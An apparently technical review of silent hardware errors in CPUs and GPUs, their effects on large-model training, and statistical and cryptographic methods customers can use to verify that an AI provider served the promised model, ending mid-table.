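Many hardware faults crash the program, so the operator knows something went wrong. To find out which ones corrupt results instead, Chatzopoulos and colleagues simulated about 225,000 faulty processors based on five real designs. Each processor had one logic gate in an arithmetic unit that always output 0 or always output 1. They ran 30 programs on each processor.

The units that add ordinary whole numbers were the least likely to cause silent errors. Programs use them to calculate memory addresses and to decide which instruction comes next, so a wrong sum often leads to a crash. Vector units, which perform the same operation on several numbers at once, caused far more of them. They mostly process data, so their mistakes tend to appear in the program's output.

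Tests on Meta's real machines showed the same pattern. On the four designs with enough data, vector floating-point units produced roughly 1,300 to 6,000 times as many silent errors as whole-number adders. These tests deliberately worked each unit hard, so the ratios would differ for ordinary programs. The simulation made the simplifying assumptions that every fault was permanent and that every gate was equally likely to be faulty. Multipliers scored badly partly because they contain about 30 times as many gates as adders.

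Silent errors can also be small. Wang and colleagues found that 99.9 percent of errors in 64-bit floating-point results changed the number by less than 0.02 percent. The corrupted bits were mostly in the number's digits, rarely in its exponent. A comparison with a tolerance of 0.1 percent would miss nearly all of these errors. Errors in 32-bit whole numbers were often much larger, and 40 percent were bigger than the correct number.

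### Why factory tests miss the defects

A factory has only a few minutes to test each chip. A defect may appear only at a certain combination of voltage, temperature and clock speed, and there isn't time to try them all. Automatic test generators also rely on simplified models of faults, such as a wire stuck at 0, but Mitra and colleagues point out that real defects often behave differently.

The time limit matters because many defects appear only within a longer sequence of instructions. Vavelidou and colleagues examined 100 defective servers from Google's data centres and reproduced the errors with a single instruction on only one. The others needed longer sequences, and sometimes a complete program. The same defect could affect several kinds of instruction, at rates that differed by a factor of up to a million. A test of one instruction might therefore run for a long time without an error,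 even though the same defect often corrupts another instruction.

Google replaces about 5,000 chips per million over their lifetime because of manufacturing defects that the factory missed, compared with an industry target of 100 to 500. The 5,000 includes chips that crash but never miscalculate silently. Google sends fewer than 10 percent of the defective chips it detects back to their makers for detailed analysis, choosing those that look most informative. The makers could not reproduce a fault in 36 percent of the returned chips. Another 29 percent failed tests that they had passed when new, so better factory tests might not have caught them.

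Data-centre operators can test processors for hours, but this does not find every fault either. In one group of tens of thousands of Alibaba processors, 560 of the 633 available tests detected no errors. Alibaba still found 90 percent of its known faulty processors before they went into service. On one Google platform, a few days of testing after installation found only 12 percent of the defective machines. These figures are not directly comparable, because Alibaba's also includes tests before installation and Google's covers defects that cause crashes.

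Google found about half of the defective machines on that platform by looking for suspicious patterns in crashes and other faults. One such pattern is repeated operating-system crashes, mostly on the same core but in different parts of the software. A programming error would more likely cause crashes in one part of the software on many cores. More than 70 percent of the cores flagged this way also corrupted data silently when engineers tested them.

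### Why error-correcting memory does not help

Error-correcting memory stores a few check bits with each number and uses them to detect and repair changes when the processor reads the number back. This works if a bit flips in storage. But if a core calculates 0 instead of 156, the memory stores 0 with the correct check bits for 0, so it detects no error. Checksums, which programs use to check files and messages, also miss errors that were already in the data when the program calculated the checksum.

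A defective core can also miscalculate the check itself. At Alibaba, a storage application kept reporting that users' data did not match its checksums. After weeks of work, engineers found a processor that sometimes gave the wrong result for an instruction used in the checksum calculation.

The data-security company Rubrik had a similar problem with encryption (Rubrik, 2026). From about April 2024, its software occasionally could not decrypt stored keys because they failed an authentication check. The cause was a processor instruction that sometimes returned a wrong answer on one cloud machine. Encryption software uses this instruction to calculate a tag, then recalculates the tag during decryption and compares the two. The comparison revealed the fault only when someone tried to use the data.

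### Another machine, another core or the same one

If 1 in 1,000 chips is defective and the defects are independent, both machines will be defective in about one in a million random pairs. Even then, an error would go unnoticed only if both machines returned the same wrong answer to the same calculation. When one machine is healthy, an exact comparison exposes any error that reaches the results, provided the operators have controlled the kernels, batch sizes and inputs so that healthy machines agree.

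The additional machines that failed Meta's test show that the independence assumption is not entirely safe. Wang and colleagues also suspect that processors of the same type or batch may be vulnerable in the same way. A second machine from a different batch reduces this risk but does not protect against a design fault that every copy shares.

A second core on the same chip is a weaker check than a second machine. In about half of the faulty processors at Alibaba, the defect affected every core, sometimes because it was in a component they all shared. The cores could still disagree, since some failed far more often than others.

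Repeating a calculation on the same core may produce the same error. Core 59 computed 1.1⁵³ as 0 every time, so a repeat would have matched the wrong result. Vavelidou and colleagues call this a consistent error. In an inconsistent error, the same instruction with the same inputs gives different results, depending on what else is happening inside the core.

Even a permanent fault can cause inconsistent errors. In one simulated processor, a faulty signal always indicated that an input was ready, whether or not it was. The processor carried out the same multiplication twice in a row. The first started before its input had arrived from memory and used a leftover zero. The input had arrived by the time the second started, so its result was correct, and comparing the two results exposed the fault.

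ITHICA, the tool they built, automatically adds such repeated instructions to ordinary programs. They tried it on more than 3,000 Google servers with suspected or confirmed defects. Its checks found 39 percent more defective servers than the programs' own checks of their final results. Mitra and colleagues likewise argue that identical errors on a repeat are not a major concern in complex chips, because the internal state changes between runs.

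These results make repetition on one core a better test than it might seem, but they come from chips that had already passed factory testing. Consistent errors are easier for a factory to catch, so they are probably less common among the chips that pass. ITHICA's repeated instructions cannot detect consistent errors. A mismatch on one core is therefore good evidence of a fault, but a match does not rule out an error like the one on core 59.

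Running every calculation twice requires roughly twice as much computing, which Wang and colleagues consider too expensive for most applications when so few processors are defective. Mitra and colleagues suggest checking only some of the time, since a defective chip will keep making errors. How well this works depends on how often the chip makes them. If a machine spends 1 percent of its time under checks and miscalculates at Google's median rate, detecting the first error would take about 14 years on average. At one error a minute, it would take less than two hours.

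## Finding faulty machines in AI training by pairing them with healthy ones

Training a large AI model can occupy thousands of chips for months, so even rare hardware faults become likely. Meta blamed silent data corruption for six unplanned interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3, which used up to 16,000 GPUs. Google estimated that such corruption occurred every week or two during Gemini's training. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, cite both reports, which cover only faults that somebody noticed. To see what unnoticed faults do, they trained the same model on a faulty machine and a healthy one side by side.

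Each training step begins with a forward pass, in which the model predicts tokens in a batch of text and the software calculates the loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions were. The backward pass then calculates the gradient, which is how much the loss would change with a small change in each of the model's weights. A program called the optimiser uses the gradient to adjust the weights, and the next step starts from the new values. One wrong number can therefore affect every later step. Large jobs also run many copies of the model on different text and average their gradients, so a single faulty chip can alter the weights of all the copies.

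### Making healthy machines agree first

Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests for silent errors. In one of these tests, the provider does a short training run and compares the results with stored correct values. Some of the machines were healthy at first and began to fail after a period of training work.

The researchers ran each faulty machine alongside one that had passed the tests. Healthy machines can also disagree if they add numbers in different orders, so the researchers used XLA, a compiler that fixes the order of instructions in advance, and gave both machines the same data and settings. All 15 healthy machines then produced the same results, so any remaining difference within a pair had to come from the faulty hardware.

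Keeping calculations in a fixed order is harder when a job runs on many machines. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, a broken network card can make the communication software add up the GPUs' gradients in a different order. In one test, using 128 GPUs instead of 64 changed the loss more than a faulty GPU did. ByteDance now fixes the order of both calculation and communication, and measured a change of less than 0.01 percent in the time per step. Servers that answer users slow down far more, probably because their batches change size from moment to moment, while training batches do not.

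### Copying values from the healthy machine

If a chip miscalculates in a model's third layer, every later layer receives different inputs and can produce different outputs, even if the chip makes no further mistakes. Ma and colleagues therefore copied correct values from the healthy machine to the faulty one, either within each layer or once per training step.

Each layer has two main parts, attention and a feed-forward network. In the layer experiment, the researchers compared the two machines' outputs after each part and overwrote the faulty machine's values with the healthy machine's. They did the same with gradients in the backward pass. Every part therefore started from correct inputs, so a mismatch in its output meant the error had occurred there. The comparison always ran on the healthy machine, because a defective chip might miscalculate the check. The method assumes that copying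 values between machines added no errors. All the machines had passed communication tests, and the network connecting them had its own error detection.

In the step experiment, errors could spread freely through the forward and backward passes. The researchers measured how much these errors changed the gradient, then copied the healthy machine's updated weights to the faulty one so that both began the next step with the same weights.

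The table shows six of the 15 machines. The gradient disturbance is the size of the difference between the two gradients, as a percentage of the size of the correct gradient, at the step where this percentage was highest.

| Machine | Average share of wrong values in attention outputs, forward pass | Worst gradient disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 2.9 percent | 5.1 percent |
| 10 | 0.48 percent | 1.0 percent |
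| 1 | 16 per million | 3.7 percent |
| 14 | 65 per trillion | 3.7 percent |
| 2 | none | 0.2 percent |
| 3 | none | practically zero |

Machines 2, 3 and 12 had no mismatches in the layer experiment, although they had failed the provider's tests. Errors on other machines could be very large. At the worst moment on machine 10, the wrong attention outputs differed from the correct ones by an average of 1,120 times the correct value.

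The errors came in bursts. Machines 7 and 14 ran for long periods without a mismatch, interrupted by sudden spikes. On machines 10 and 11, errors peaked in the first few steps, which Ma and colleagues think was due to the heavy load of starting a training run.

Measuring the errors also made them rarer. Machine 14 hardly ever miscalculated in the layer experiment, but in the step experiment its gradient was wrong at every step. Ma and colleagues explain that constant copying in the layer experiment left the chips idle more often, and these faults tend to appear under load. The step experiment also used a model with twice as many layers and much larger batches, so copying may not account for the whole difference. Whatever the cause, the rates in the middle column probably understate how often the machines would miscalculate in normal training.

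### Weights that drift while the loss looks normal

Ma and colleagues then trained a model of about 8 billion weights for 2,500 steps without copying anything between paired machines. The loss on each faulty machine was nearly identical to its healthy partner's, but their weights moved steadily apart. Machine 13's weights exactly matched its partner's until about step 450, then began to diverge quickly.

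The weights drifted at similar speeds on most machines, even though some made far more errors than others. Ma and colleagues conclude that an error mainly pushes training onto a different path, and that the training process itself then widens the gap. The distance between two sets of final weights is therefore a poor measure of how many errors occurred, and engineers need to find the earliest difference to locate a fault.

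Models with different weights can be equally accurate. When the researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B on six sets of questions, most faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy one's. For comparison, they also trained on a healthy machine with the examples in a different order. On five of the six sets, reordering the examples changed more answers than the hardware faults did, apart from two runs on machine 6 that failed completely. Machines 2 and 12 gave the same answers as the healthy machine on all six sets.

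On the CosmosQA set, the loss spiked partway through training on machines 4 and 7, then recovered. On machine 6 the spike came near the end, and the finished model got no questions right, compared with 91 percent for the healthy machine's model. Machine 6 also scored zero on another set, RACE, but produced normal results on the other four. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, which also compares real faulty hardware with healthy machines, found that the damage depended strongly on how stable the training was.

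### Finding one faulty GPU among thousands

Ma and colleagues already knew which machines were faulty, but operators of a large training job usually see only a crash or an odd loss curve, and tend to suspect the software first. In one case at ByteDance, engineers restarted a job ten times from the same saved weights. Six runs had loss spikes, some at quite different steps, and the other four looked normal. A programming error would usually appear at the same point each time.

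Zheng and colleagues studied 23 GPUs with confirmed defects and found that standard stress tests missed more than 60 percent of defective devices. Lei, Zheng and colleagues, also at ByteDance, report in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (2026) that NVIDIA's diagnostic suite finds about 70 percent, so the detection rate evidently depends on the tests and the GPUs. As with faulty processors, many of these faults depend on the operation and the numbers being processed. Even when Zheng and colleagues replayed the exact work that had raised an alarm, some GPUs made an error every time, while others did so in only one of 100 million replays.

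The SDCHunter system divides the job's GPUs into two groups and gives both the same data. Each group calculates short fingerprints of the numbers that pass between major stages of the model, which adds about 3 percent to the running time. A mismatch shows which part of the cluster to remove, and training can resume without it. The system then replays the faulty step on the suspect GPUs and a healthy group, and compares every layer to find the first difference.

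Checking after every kernel from the start would locate the fault more directly, but it increased the running time by 684 percent. It could also hide the fault, as on Ma's machine 14. Detailed monitoring lowered the error rate on two defective GPUs. SDCHunter had dealt with 40 incidents by the time the paper appeared.

### Injected faults: which errors fade and which persist

Real faulty machines show what happens in practice, but researchers cannot choose where or when the errors occur. Four other studies from 2026 injected artificial faults, which gave researchers that control but made the results depend on how realistic the faults were.

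Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, simulated the logic gates of a data-centre GPU, fixed one signal at a time at 0 or 1, and ran 63 small programs. Of about 600 million wrong values, 51 percent were zeros and only 1 percent were infinities or NaN, a marker for an undefined result such as 0 divided by 0. Training software often checks for infinities and NaN, but these checks would catch few of the errors as they occur. Zeros may be less common in practice, because the simulated memory started out full of them and some faults stopped the program from overwriting them. Among the values with flipped bits, fewer than 40 percent had just one flipped bit, although many earlier studies had injected single flips.

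In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2 models on 16 NVIDIA H100 GPUs while reproducing error patterns from a simulated H100. Each of their 7,664 runs simulated one defective GPU. In 57 to 76 percent of runs, depending on the set-up, the finished model predicted text about as well as one trained without faults. Errors in up to 1 percent of steps made no clear difference, but rates of 5 percent or more could do harm, especially early in training.

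The remaining runs crashed or produced a worse model, and the number format affected which was more likely. With the smaller model in FP16, 17 percent of runs crashed and 11 percent finished with noticeably different quality. In an 8-bit format, 42 percent crashed and only 0.5 percent finished with noticeably different quality. As in Ma's experiments, weights could drift far from the correct ones while the loss looked normal. Some models with this hidden drift also did worse on two language tests.

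In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied which errors leave lasting damage. In 1 percent of training steps, they corrupted 100,000 numbers in one part of a small model by flipping four random bits in each. Errors in the feed-forward network or in attention's values caused large jumps in the loss, which later steps mostly repaired. Errors in attention's queries and keys barely changed the loss at first but left the largest difference at the end.

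Attention compares a token's query with the keys of earlier tokens to set a weight for each one, then adds up their values using those weights. The weights always sum to 1, so a wrong query or key mixes ordinary values in the wrong proportions, and the result looks normal in size. A hugely wrong value is easy to spot because it passes through at roughly its full size.

The studies disagree about whether errors do more harm in the forward or the backward pass. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao found in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) that single-bit faults inside matrix multiplications did lasting harm almost only in the backward pass. Tyagi and colleagues found that forward-pass errors did considerable harm, while errors in the weight gradients did little, partly because averaging over 16 GPUs diluted them. Altenbernd and colleagues used one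 GPU, so no such averaging diluted their errors.

The types of error also differed. Altenbernd and colleagues found a measurable effect on the loss only when they flipped bits in a number's exponent, and those bits were the least likely to flip in Tung's simulation. Studies that flip bits at random may therefore exaggerate the typical damage. They also leave out erroneous zeros, which made up half of Tung's errors.

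### Checking a matrix multiplication without repeating it

Most of the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication, and there is a cheap way to check it. Suppose a GPU has calculated C = AB, where A and B are n-by-n matrices. For any vector x, a correct C must satisfy

Cx = A(Bx).

Calculating the right-hand side only requires multiplying x by B and then multiplying the result by A. Together with Cx, this takes about 3n² multiplications, while calculating C in the usual way takes n³. For n = 4,096, that is about 50 million instead of 69 billion.

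If x is all ones, the check compares the sum of each row of C with the matching entry of A(Bx). Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which add up to 41 and 93. Bx is (11, 15), so A(Bx) is also (41, 93). If the GPU returns 54 instead of 50, the second row adds up to 97 instead of 93, and the check finds the error.

Two errors in the same row can cancel, such as 47 instead of 43 and 46 instead of 50. Choosing each entry of x at random as 0 or 1 limits how often this happens. If an entry of C is wrong, then whatever the other entries of x are, at most one of the two possible values for the entry that multiplies it can make the row's errors cancel. The check therefore misses a wrong C at most half the time, and each repeat with a new random x at least halves the chance of missing it.

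This reasoning assumes exact arithmetic. On a real machine the two routes round differently, so the checker has to allow a tolerance. Ma and colleagues raised an alarm only if the largest difference exceeded

k × u × ‖A‖ × ‖B‖,

where k is the number of products in each sum, u is the rounding unit of the number format, and ‖A‖ is the largest row total in A when every number counts as positive. Take two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices of numbers about 1 in size with random signs. In 32-bit arithmetic, u is about 0.00000012, so k × u is about 0.0005. Each norm is about 4,096, and the tolerance comes to about 8,000. But a typical entry of C is only about 64, because most of the positive and negative products cancel. A fault could replace that entry with zero, or multiply it by 100, without raising an alarm.

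This probably helps explain why the check failed on Ma's machines. It raised frequent alarms on machine 14 and few or none on the others. Ma and colleagues also suggest that the extra work may have reduced the load that brings out the faults, and that some errors may have occurred outside matrix multiplication. When they applied the check unchanged to BF16, it raised alarms even on healthy machines.

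Lei and colleagues' system, AEGIS, makes this check work with BF16. A GPU's matrix unit usually keeps its running totals in 32 bits and rounds them to BF16 only at the end. Just above 64, BF16 numbers are 0.5 apart, so rounding 4,096 entries of that size would typically shift their sum by about 9, enough to hide a small fault. AEGIS adds up the 32-bit totals before they are rounded, so it can detect much smaller errors.

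AEGIS also sets its tolerance from recently measured differences instead of the theoretical worst case. If a difference exceeds the tolerance, AEGIS treats the result only as suspicious. It saves the relevant row, recalculates it when the GPU would otherwise be idle, and compares the two results bit for bit. A false alarm therefore uses a little idle GPU time and does not interrupt training.

During 35 million GPU-hours of real training, AEGIS found 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs. For a job with 10,000 GPUs, that is about one incident every eight days, close to Google's estimate for Gemini. Most of the incidents had triggered no alarm in the training software. Engineers found only one other incident by other means.

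All of these faults were intermittent, but the method is more likely to detect that kind. AEGIS repeats a suspect calculation with weights still in the same GPU's memory, so an error that repeated exactly would look like a false alarm. Some of the GPUs that Zheng and colleagues tested against healthy ones gave wrong results every time.

### Full duplication and cheaper checks

Running all the work on a second set of machines takes twice the hardware, and voting among three sets takes three times as much. *SpareTrain*, by Park, Kim and colleagues, describes a system that executes every operation twice with only 3 to 14 percent overhead compared with unprotected training. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results after the forward pass and recalculates them for the backward pass, so much of the work already happens twice. The system uses this repetition and runs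 the remaining repeats when GPUs would otherwise be waiting.

Other systems repeat less of the computation. Xia and colleagues recalculate only the queries and keys, whose errors are hardest to detect later. For the rest of the forward pass, they look for unusual changes in the size of the numbers. With ten corrupted numbers, this second check detected only 35 percent of faults in one model and 15 percent in another. In the backward pass, they scale up the gradients so that a flipped exponent bit is more likely to shrink a number than enlarge it.

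Altenbernd and colleagues look for sudden jumps in the size of the weight updates and repeat the last step when they find one. In their smallest model, injected faults raised the final loss from 3.50 to 3.61, and repeating the suspect steps brought it back to 3.50. However, they switched the faults off during each repeat, and a real defect might corrupt the repeated step too.

| Method | Extra running time or hardware | Errors it can miss |
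|---|---|---|
| Second set of machines | 100 percent | Faults that both sets share |
| Park and colleagues | 3 to 14 percent | Errors that repeat on the same GPU |
| Xia and colleagues | 1.7 to 6.8 percent | Small errors outside queries and keys |
| Altenbernd and colleagues | About 1 percent | Errors that barely change the size of an update |
| Lei and colleagues | 0.86 percent | Errors within the tolerance or in operations it skips |

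These overheads were measured on different models and hardware. When Xia and colleagues ran Altenbernd's method on their own models, it added 11 to 12 percent overhead, though they were promoting a competing method.

After the matrix check failed, Ma and colleagues proposed a form of pairing that needs less hardware. A job that trains many copies of a model could add one extra copy, which would repeat the work of a different copy at each step and compare the gradients. With 100 copies, this takes about 1 percent more hardware and checks each copy once every 100 steps. A machine that miscalculated at every step would fail its first check, but one that miscalculated once in 10,000 steps would take a million steps on average to detect. In Tyagi's experiments, errors that rare had no clear effect on the finished model, but on Ma's machine 6, a single loss spike near the end of training ruined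 a model.

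## Checking an AI provider's answers by running the model again

A customer who pays for a particular AI model receives only text. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider could save money unnoticed, such as running a smaller model, storing its weights with fewer bits, dropping part of a long conversation or reusing an old answer. Quality can also fall by accident, as it did with Anthropic's serving faults. When Moonshot AI tested companies that serve its Kimi K2 model, some of their versions matched the reference version only 61 to 72 percent of the time on rough measures of how the model used software tools.

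Someone else can check a provider's answer by running the same model on the same prompt. But the two answers may differ even if the provider is honest, because servers usually pick tokens at random. Even without that randomness, a different batch size or type of GPU can change how the calculations are rounded, which can change the answer. The checker therefore has to work out how much disagreement is normal before treating any of it as evidence against the provider.

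### Using the same random numbers

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called Token-DiFR, short for "token divergence from reference". The provider and the verifier use the same seed, so they draw the same random numbers. The verifier gives its copy of the model the prompt and the provider's finished text together, and the model calculates the logits at every position in one pass, without writing its own answer. The verifier judges each token given the provider's own earlier tokens, so one early difference does not spoil the rest of the comparison. Reading the text this way is also typically three to five times as fast as writing it.

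Most serving programs, including vLLM, pick a token by adding a random number to every logit and taking the largest total. The temperature setting determines how much the random numbers count. If ℓ(i) is the logit of token i, g(i) is its random number and T is the temperature, the total is

z(i) = ℓ(i) + T × g(i).

Let v be the token with the highest total in the verifier's calculation, and c the token that the provider sent. The score is

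z(v) − z(c).

It is zero if the two tokens are the same, and otherwise measures how far the provider's token fell below the verifier's choice. The example below uses three possible tokens, a temperature of 1, and made-up logits and random numbers.

| Token | Invented logit | Invented random number | Total | Score if the provider sent this token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 5.00 | 0.10 | 5.10 | 0 |
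| Lyon | 4.20 | 0.85 | 5.05 | 0.05 |
| Nice | 3.00 | 1.50 | 4.50 | 0.60 |

The verifier would pick "Paris". If rounding on the provider's machine lowered the logit for "Paris" by 0.03 and raised the logit for "Lyon" by the same amount, an honest provider would send "Lyon". Sending "Nice" would require a shift of 0.60, which rounding rarely causes. Without the shared seed, neither token would look suspicious, because a server with these logits picks "Lyon" about 28 percent of the time and "Nice" about 9 percent.

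Servers often exclude improbable tokens before choosing one. If the verifier's copy would have excluded the provider's token, the score is infinite, so Karvonen and colleagues cap all scores.

### Setting the threshold from honest machines

One token's score is weak evidence, so the verifier averages the scores of many tokens and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, it runs the promised model on machines it trusts and scores their output in the same way. If it scored 1,000 of these samples and set the threshold at the tenth-highest average, about 1 percent of samples from an honest provider would raise a false alarm. That is about ten false alarms in every 1,000 samples, so the verifier should collect more text before accusing a provider.

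The choice of cap also affects how many tokens are needed, and in some tests a well-chosen cap reduced that number more than fivefold. A cap that only one honest score in 1,000 exceeds worked well for detecting compressed models, while a higher cap was better for faults that affect few tokens.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models on 2,000 conversational prompts, with up to 512 tokens per answer. They report that over 98 percent of tokens matched between honest providers and the verifier, though the rate was lower in two setups with Qwen3-30B-A3B. They then made deliberate changes, such as compressing the model's weights from 16 bits to 4, or storing attention's keys and values in 8 bits.

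The next table gives the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models to check. Each figure is the probability that a sample from the altered set-up scores higher than an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Change | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 0.9999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Weights in 4 bits | 0.978 | 0.9993 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
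| Keys and values in 8 bits | 0.832 | 0.922 | 0.979 | 1.000 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.624 | 0.769 |

Token-DiFR detected 4-bit compression almost perfectly within 300 tokens. On a stricter measure, which allows at most 1 percent false alarms, it scored 0.977 at 300 tokens and 1.000 at 1,000 tokens.

The method needs this many tokens because an altered model usually produces the same tokens as the original. The 4-bit model's tokens matched the verifier's 93 percent of the time. Even with the wrong seed, 85 percent matched, since one token is often so probable that the random numbers make no difference.

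### Why mixed hardware hides small changes

The honest samples behind these results came from both A100 and H200 GPUs. The verifier used an H200, so honest samples from A100s matched its results less often. The table below compares honest and altered set-ups for the same model. The last column gives the score that one token in 100 exceeded, not counting tokens the verifier would have excluded.

| Provider's set-up | Tokens that matched | Score exceeded by 1 token in 100 |
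|---|---|---|
| Honest: one H200, same software as the verifier | 99.9 percent | 0.00 |
| Honest: four H200s sharing each calculation | 98 percent | 0.10 |
| Honest: one A100 | 97 percent | 0.61 |
| Honest: one H200, HuggingFace software | 95 percent | 2.26 |
| Altered: temperature 1.1 | 99 percent | 0.00 |
| Altered: keys and values in 8 bits | 96 percent | 0.52 |
| Altered: weights in 4 bits | 93 percent | 1.35 |

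If the verifier accepts answers from A100s as honest, it has to set the threshold high enough for their scores to pass, so answers generated at a slightly higher temperature pass too. When Karvonen and colleagues compared only H200s with H200s, they detected the temperature change reliably within a few thousand tokens. With the two smaller models, mixing the GPUs made almost no difference. The researchers could not tell whether the larger model varied more because it sends tokens through different sub-networks or because of the serving software.

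The HuggingFace software ran the right model at full precision, but it scored higher than the set-up with 8-bit keys and values. Karvonen and colleagues left it out of the honest group for their main results because including it made the 8-bit change hard to detect. The customer must decide whether such a set-up counts as honest, since statistics cannot settle it. A verifier could keep a separate threshold for each kind of hardware, but a cheating provider would have a reason to claim to use the hardware with the highest threshold.

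Other statistics, such as cross-entropy, can fill some of the gaps. Cross-entropy measures how improbable the provider's tokens are according to the verifier's model. It needs no shared seed, and it detected the temperature change that Token-DiFR missed. But a provider can evade this check by running a compressed model at a lower temperature, chosen so that its average cross-entropy looks normal. In a test of this method, cross-entropy did little better than guessing, while Token-DiFR still worked.

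Rare faults can also fail to show up in an average. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a fault that made the server choose at random between the two most probable tokens 1 percent of the time. The average score did not reveal the fault on mixed hardware, but counting only the most extreme scores separated faulty from honest samples perfectly at 10,000 tokens.

### Testing five public services

At temperature zero, a provider has no random numbers to share, so anyone with the weights can check its answers without its help. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to each of five companies serving Llama 3.1 8B and scored about 500,000 tokens from each. For comparison, they scored output from their own copies of the model at different levels of compression.

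Groq's score was close to that of the uncompressed model. SiliconFlow's was close to that of an 8-bit version, which is what it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more, but this did not show that they had compressed the model. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older template for turning messages into prompts, so, as with the date in Llama's template, the two sides were giving the model different input. This probably explains much of the difference.

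A provider could pass this test by running the proper model only for requests at temperature zero. To check ordinary traffic, the verifier needs the seed and the provider's exact method of choosing tokens. Karvonen and colleagues recommend that providers adopt a common method, which usually takes only a few dozen lines of code. They have not tested Token-DiFR with speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes tokens and the large one accepts or replaces them.

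### Fingerprints of a model's internal values

A token shows only which candidate scored highest. The numbers inside the model carry more information, because they can change slightly even when the token stays the same. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider sends a short fingerprint of these numbers, and the verifier compares it with its own.

Every 32 tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest numbers in the model's last layer. It uses the largest because rounding affects them less than small ones. The provider then finds a polynomial that passes through 128 points, one for each number's position and value, and sends its coefficients. The fingerprint takes 258 bytes, compared with about 262,000 for the complete last layer over the same 32 tokens.

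The verifier runs its own copy of the model on the finished text and compares the exponents and digits of these numbers. TOPLOC allows up to 38 of the 128 exponents to differ. In tests without tampering, which included A100 and RTX 4090 GPUs and three attention kernels, at most 28 differed. When the provider secretly added instructions to the prompt, at least 67 differed, and when it used another model, at least 125 did. Compressing the model to 8 bits gave results much closer to the threshold, and Karvonen and colleagues argue that a single threshold for all models fails to detect such small changes.

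*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes how TOPLOC was used in training a model with computers the organisers did not control. Checking the answers was up to 100 times faster than generating them. The verifier could also check only a random selection, since contributors would not know which answers it would choose.

Activation-DiFR, the second method from Karvonen and colleagues, compresses the internal numbers differently. Let a be the list of numbers for one token in the provider's model, and b the corresponding list in the verifier's. Both sides multiply their list by the same random matrix P, which might turn 4,096 numbers into eight. The score is the distance between the two short lists,

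‖Pa − Pb‖.

Random matrices of this kind roughly preserve distances, so lists that were far apart usually stay far apart. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, two tokens were enough to distinguish 4-bit compression from honest samples with a probability of 0.9997. When the provider used an A100 and the verifier an H200, detecting 8-bit keys and values almost perfectly took 7.25 bytes per token, compared with 32 for TOPLOC. When both used H200s, it took about 0.3 bytes per token, compared with 0.6 for TOPLOC.

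Matching internal values prove only that the model would calculate those values when given that text, not that it generated the text. A provider could generate an answer with a small, cheap model, run the promised model on it once, and send the correct fingerprints. When false alarms were limited to 1 percent, Activation-DiFR was no better than guessing at detecting a wrong seed or a changed temperature.

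Karvonen and colleagues argue that this trick saves little, because the provider still has to run the promised model. But a model needs less computation to read a text than to write it, so a cheating provider could save some. Token-DiFR addresses this by checking each token against the shared random numbers. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both methods where the stakes are high.

### EigenAI: exact repetition on one type of GPU

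If honest machines always agree bit for bit, the verifier needs no threshold. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that achieves this agreement by fixing the GPU type, driver, software and seed for every request, and by replacing kernels that could change the order of addition.

The provider signs a record of the request and the answer and publishes it in encrypted form. For a limited time, anyone can challenge the answer. A group of verifiers then repeats the calculation on the same type of GPU and compares the outputs byte by byte. To keep the customer's data private, they work inside secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer that can prove which program they are running. If fewer than two thirds of the verifiers confirm the answer, the provider loses money it deposited in advance.

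This penalty has to be large if challenges are rare. When the chance of a challenge is 1 percent, cheating is unprofitable only if a provider that is caught loses more than 99 times what it would have gained.

In 10,000 runs on two H100 machines, every result was identical. An A100 and an H100 never produced identical results, but their texts may sometimes have matched, because the test also compared the logits, which typically differed by about 0.0000001. At one point, supposedly identical machines produced different results because of faulty memory, and turning on error correction solved the problem.

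The exact kernels slowed answers by only 1.8 percent, far less than most of the slowdowns researchers have measured with vLLM and SGLang. But the speed test used only a batch size of eight, and the test of whether results stayed the same varied the batch size by only 20 percent. Neither test shows how the system would handle the changing load on a large public server.

A fault in the GPU design or the software would affect all the verifiers. Such a fault matters less here than on the Space Shuttle, because the customer wants to know whether the provider ran the promised program. But if that program contains a faulty kernel, a wrong answer would pass the check.

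### Cryptographic proofs and what they cost

A cryptographic proof lets the verifier check an answer without running the model. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties the provider to one set of weights without listing them. With each answer, it sends a proof that applying the model's rules to those weights and the prompt gives that answer. Checking the proof takes far less work than creating it.

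Until recently, this was too slow for large language models. In 2025, Ong and colleagues estimated that zkLLM, a system from 2024, would need about 23 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights, assuming a separate proof for every token.

Proving only part of the calculation reduces the work. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) divides a model into chunks. The provider commits to the numbers that pass between the chunks, and only then learns which chunks it must prove. If it could predict the selection, it could keep changing a false number until the chunks next to it were not selected. On the small model GPT-2, each attempt took only 12.5 milliseconds.

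With TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, proving all 47 chunks took 1,256 seconds, and proving seven took 277. In September 2026, Lim and Yong also reported a run with Llama-2-70B, in which they proved five of 163 chunks, two at the ends and three at random:

| Step for Llama-2-70B | Time |
|---|---|
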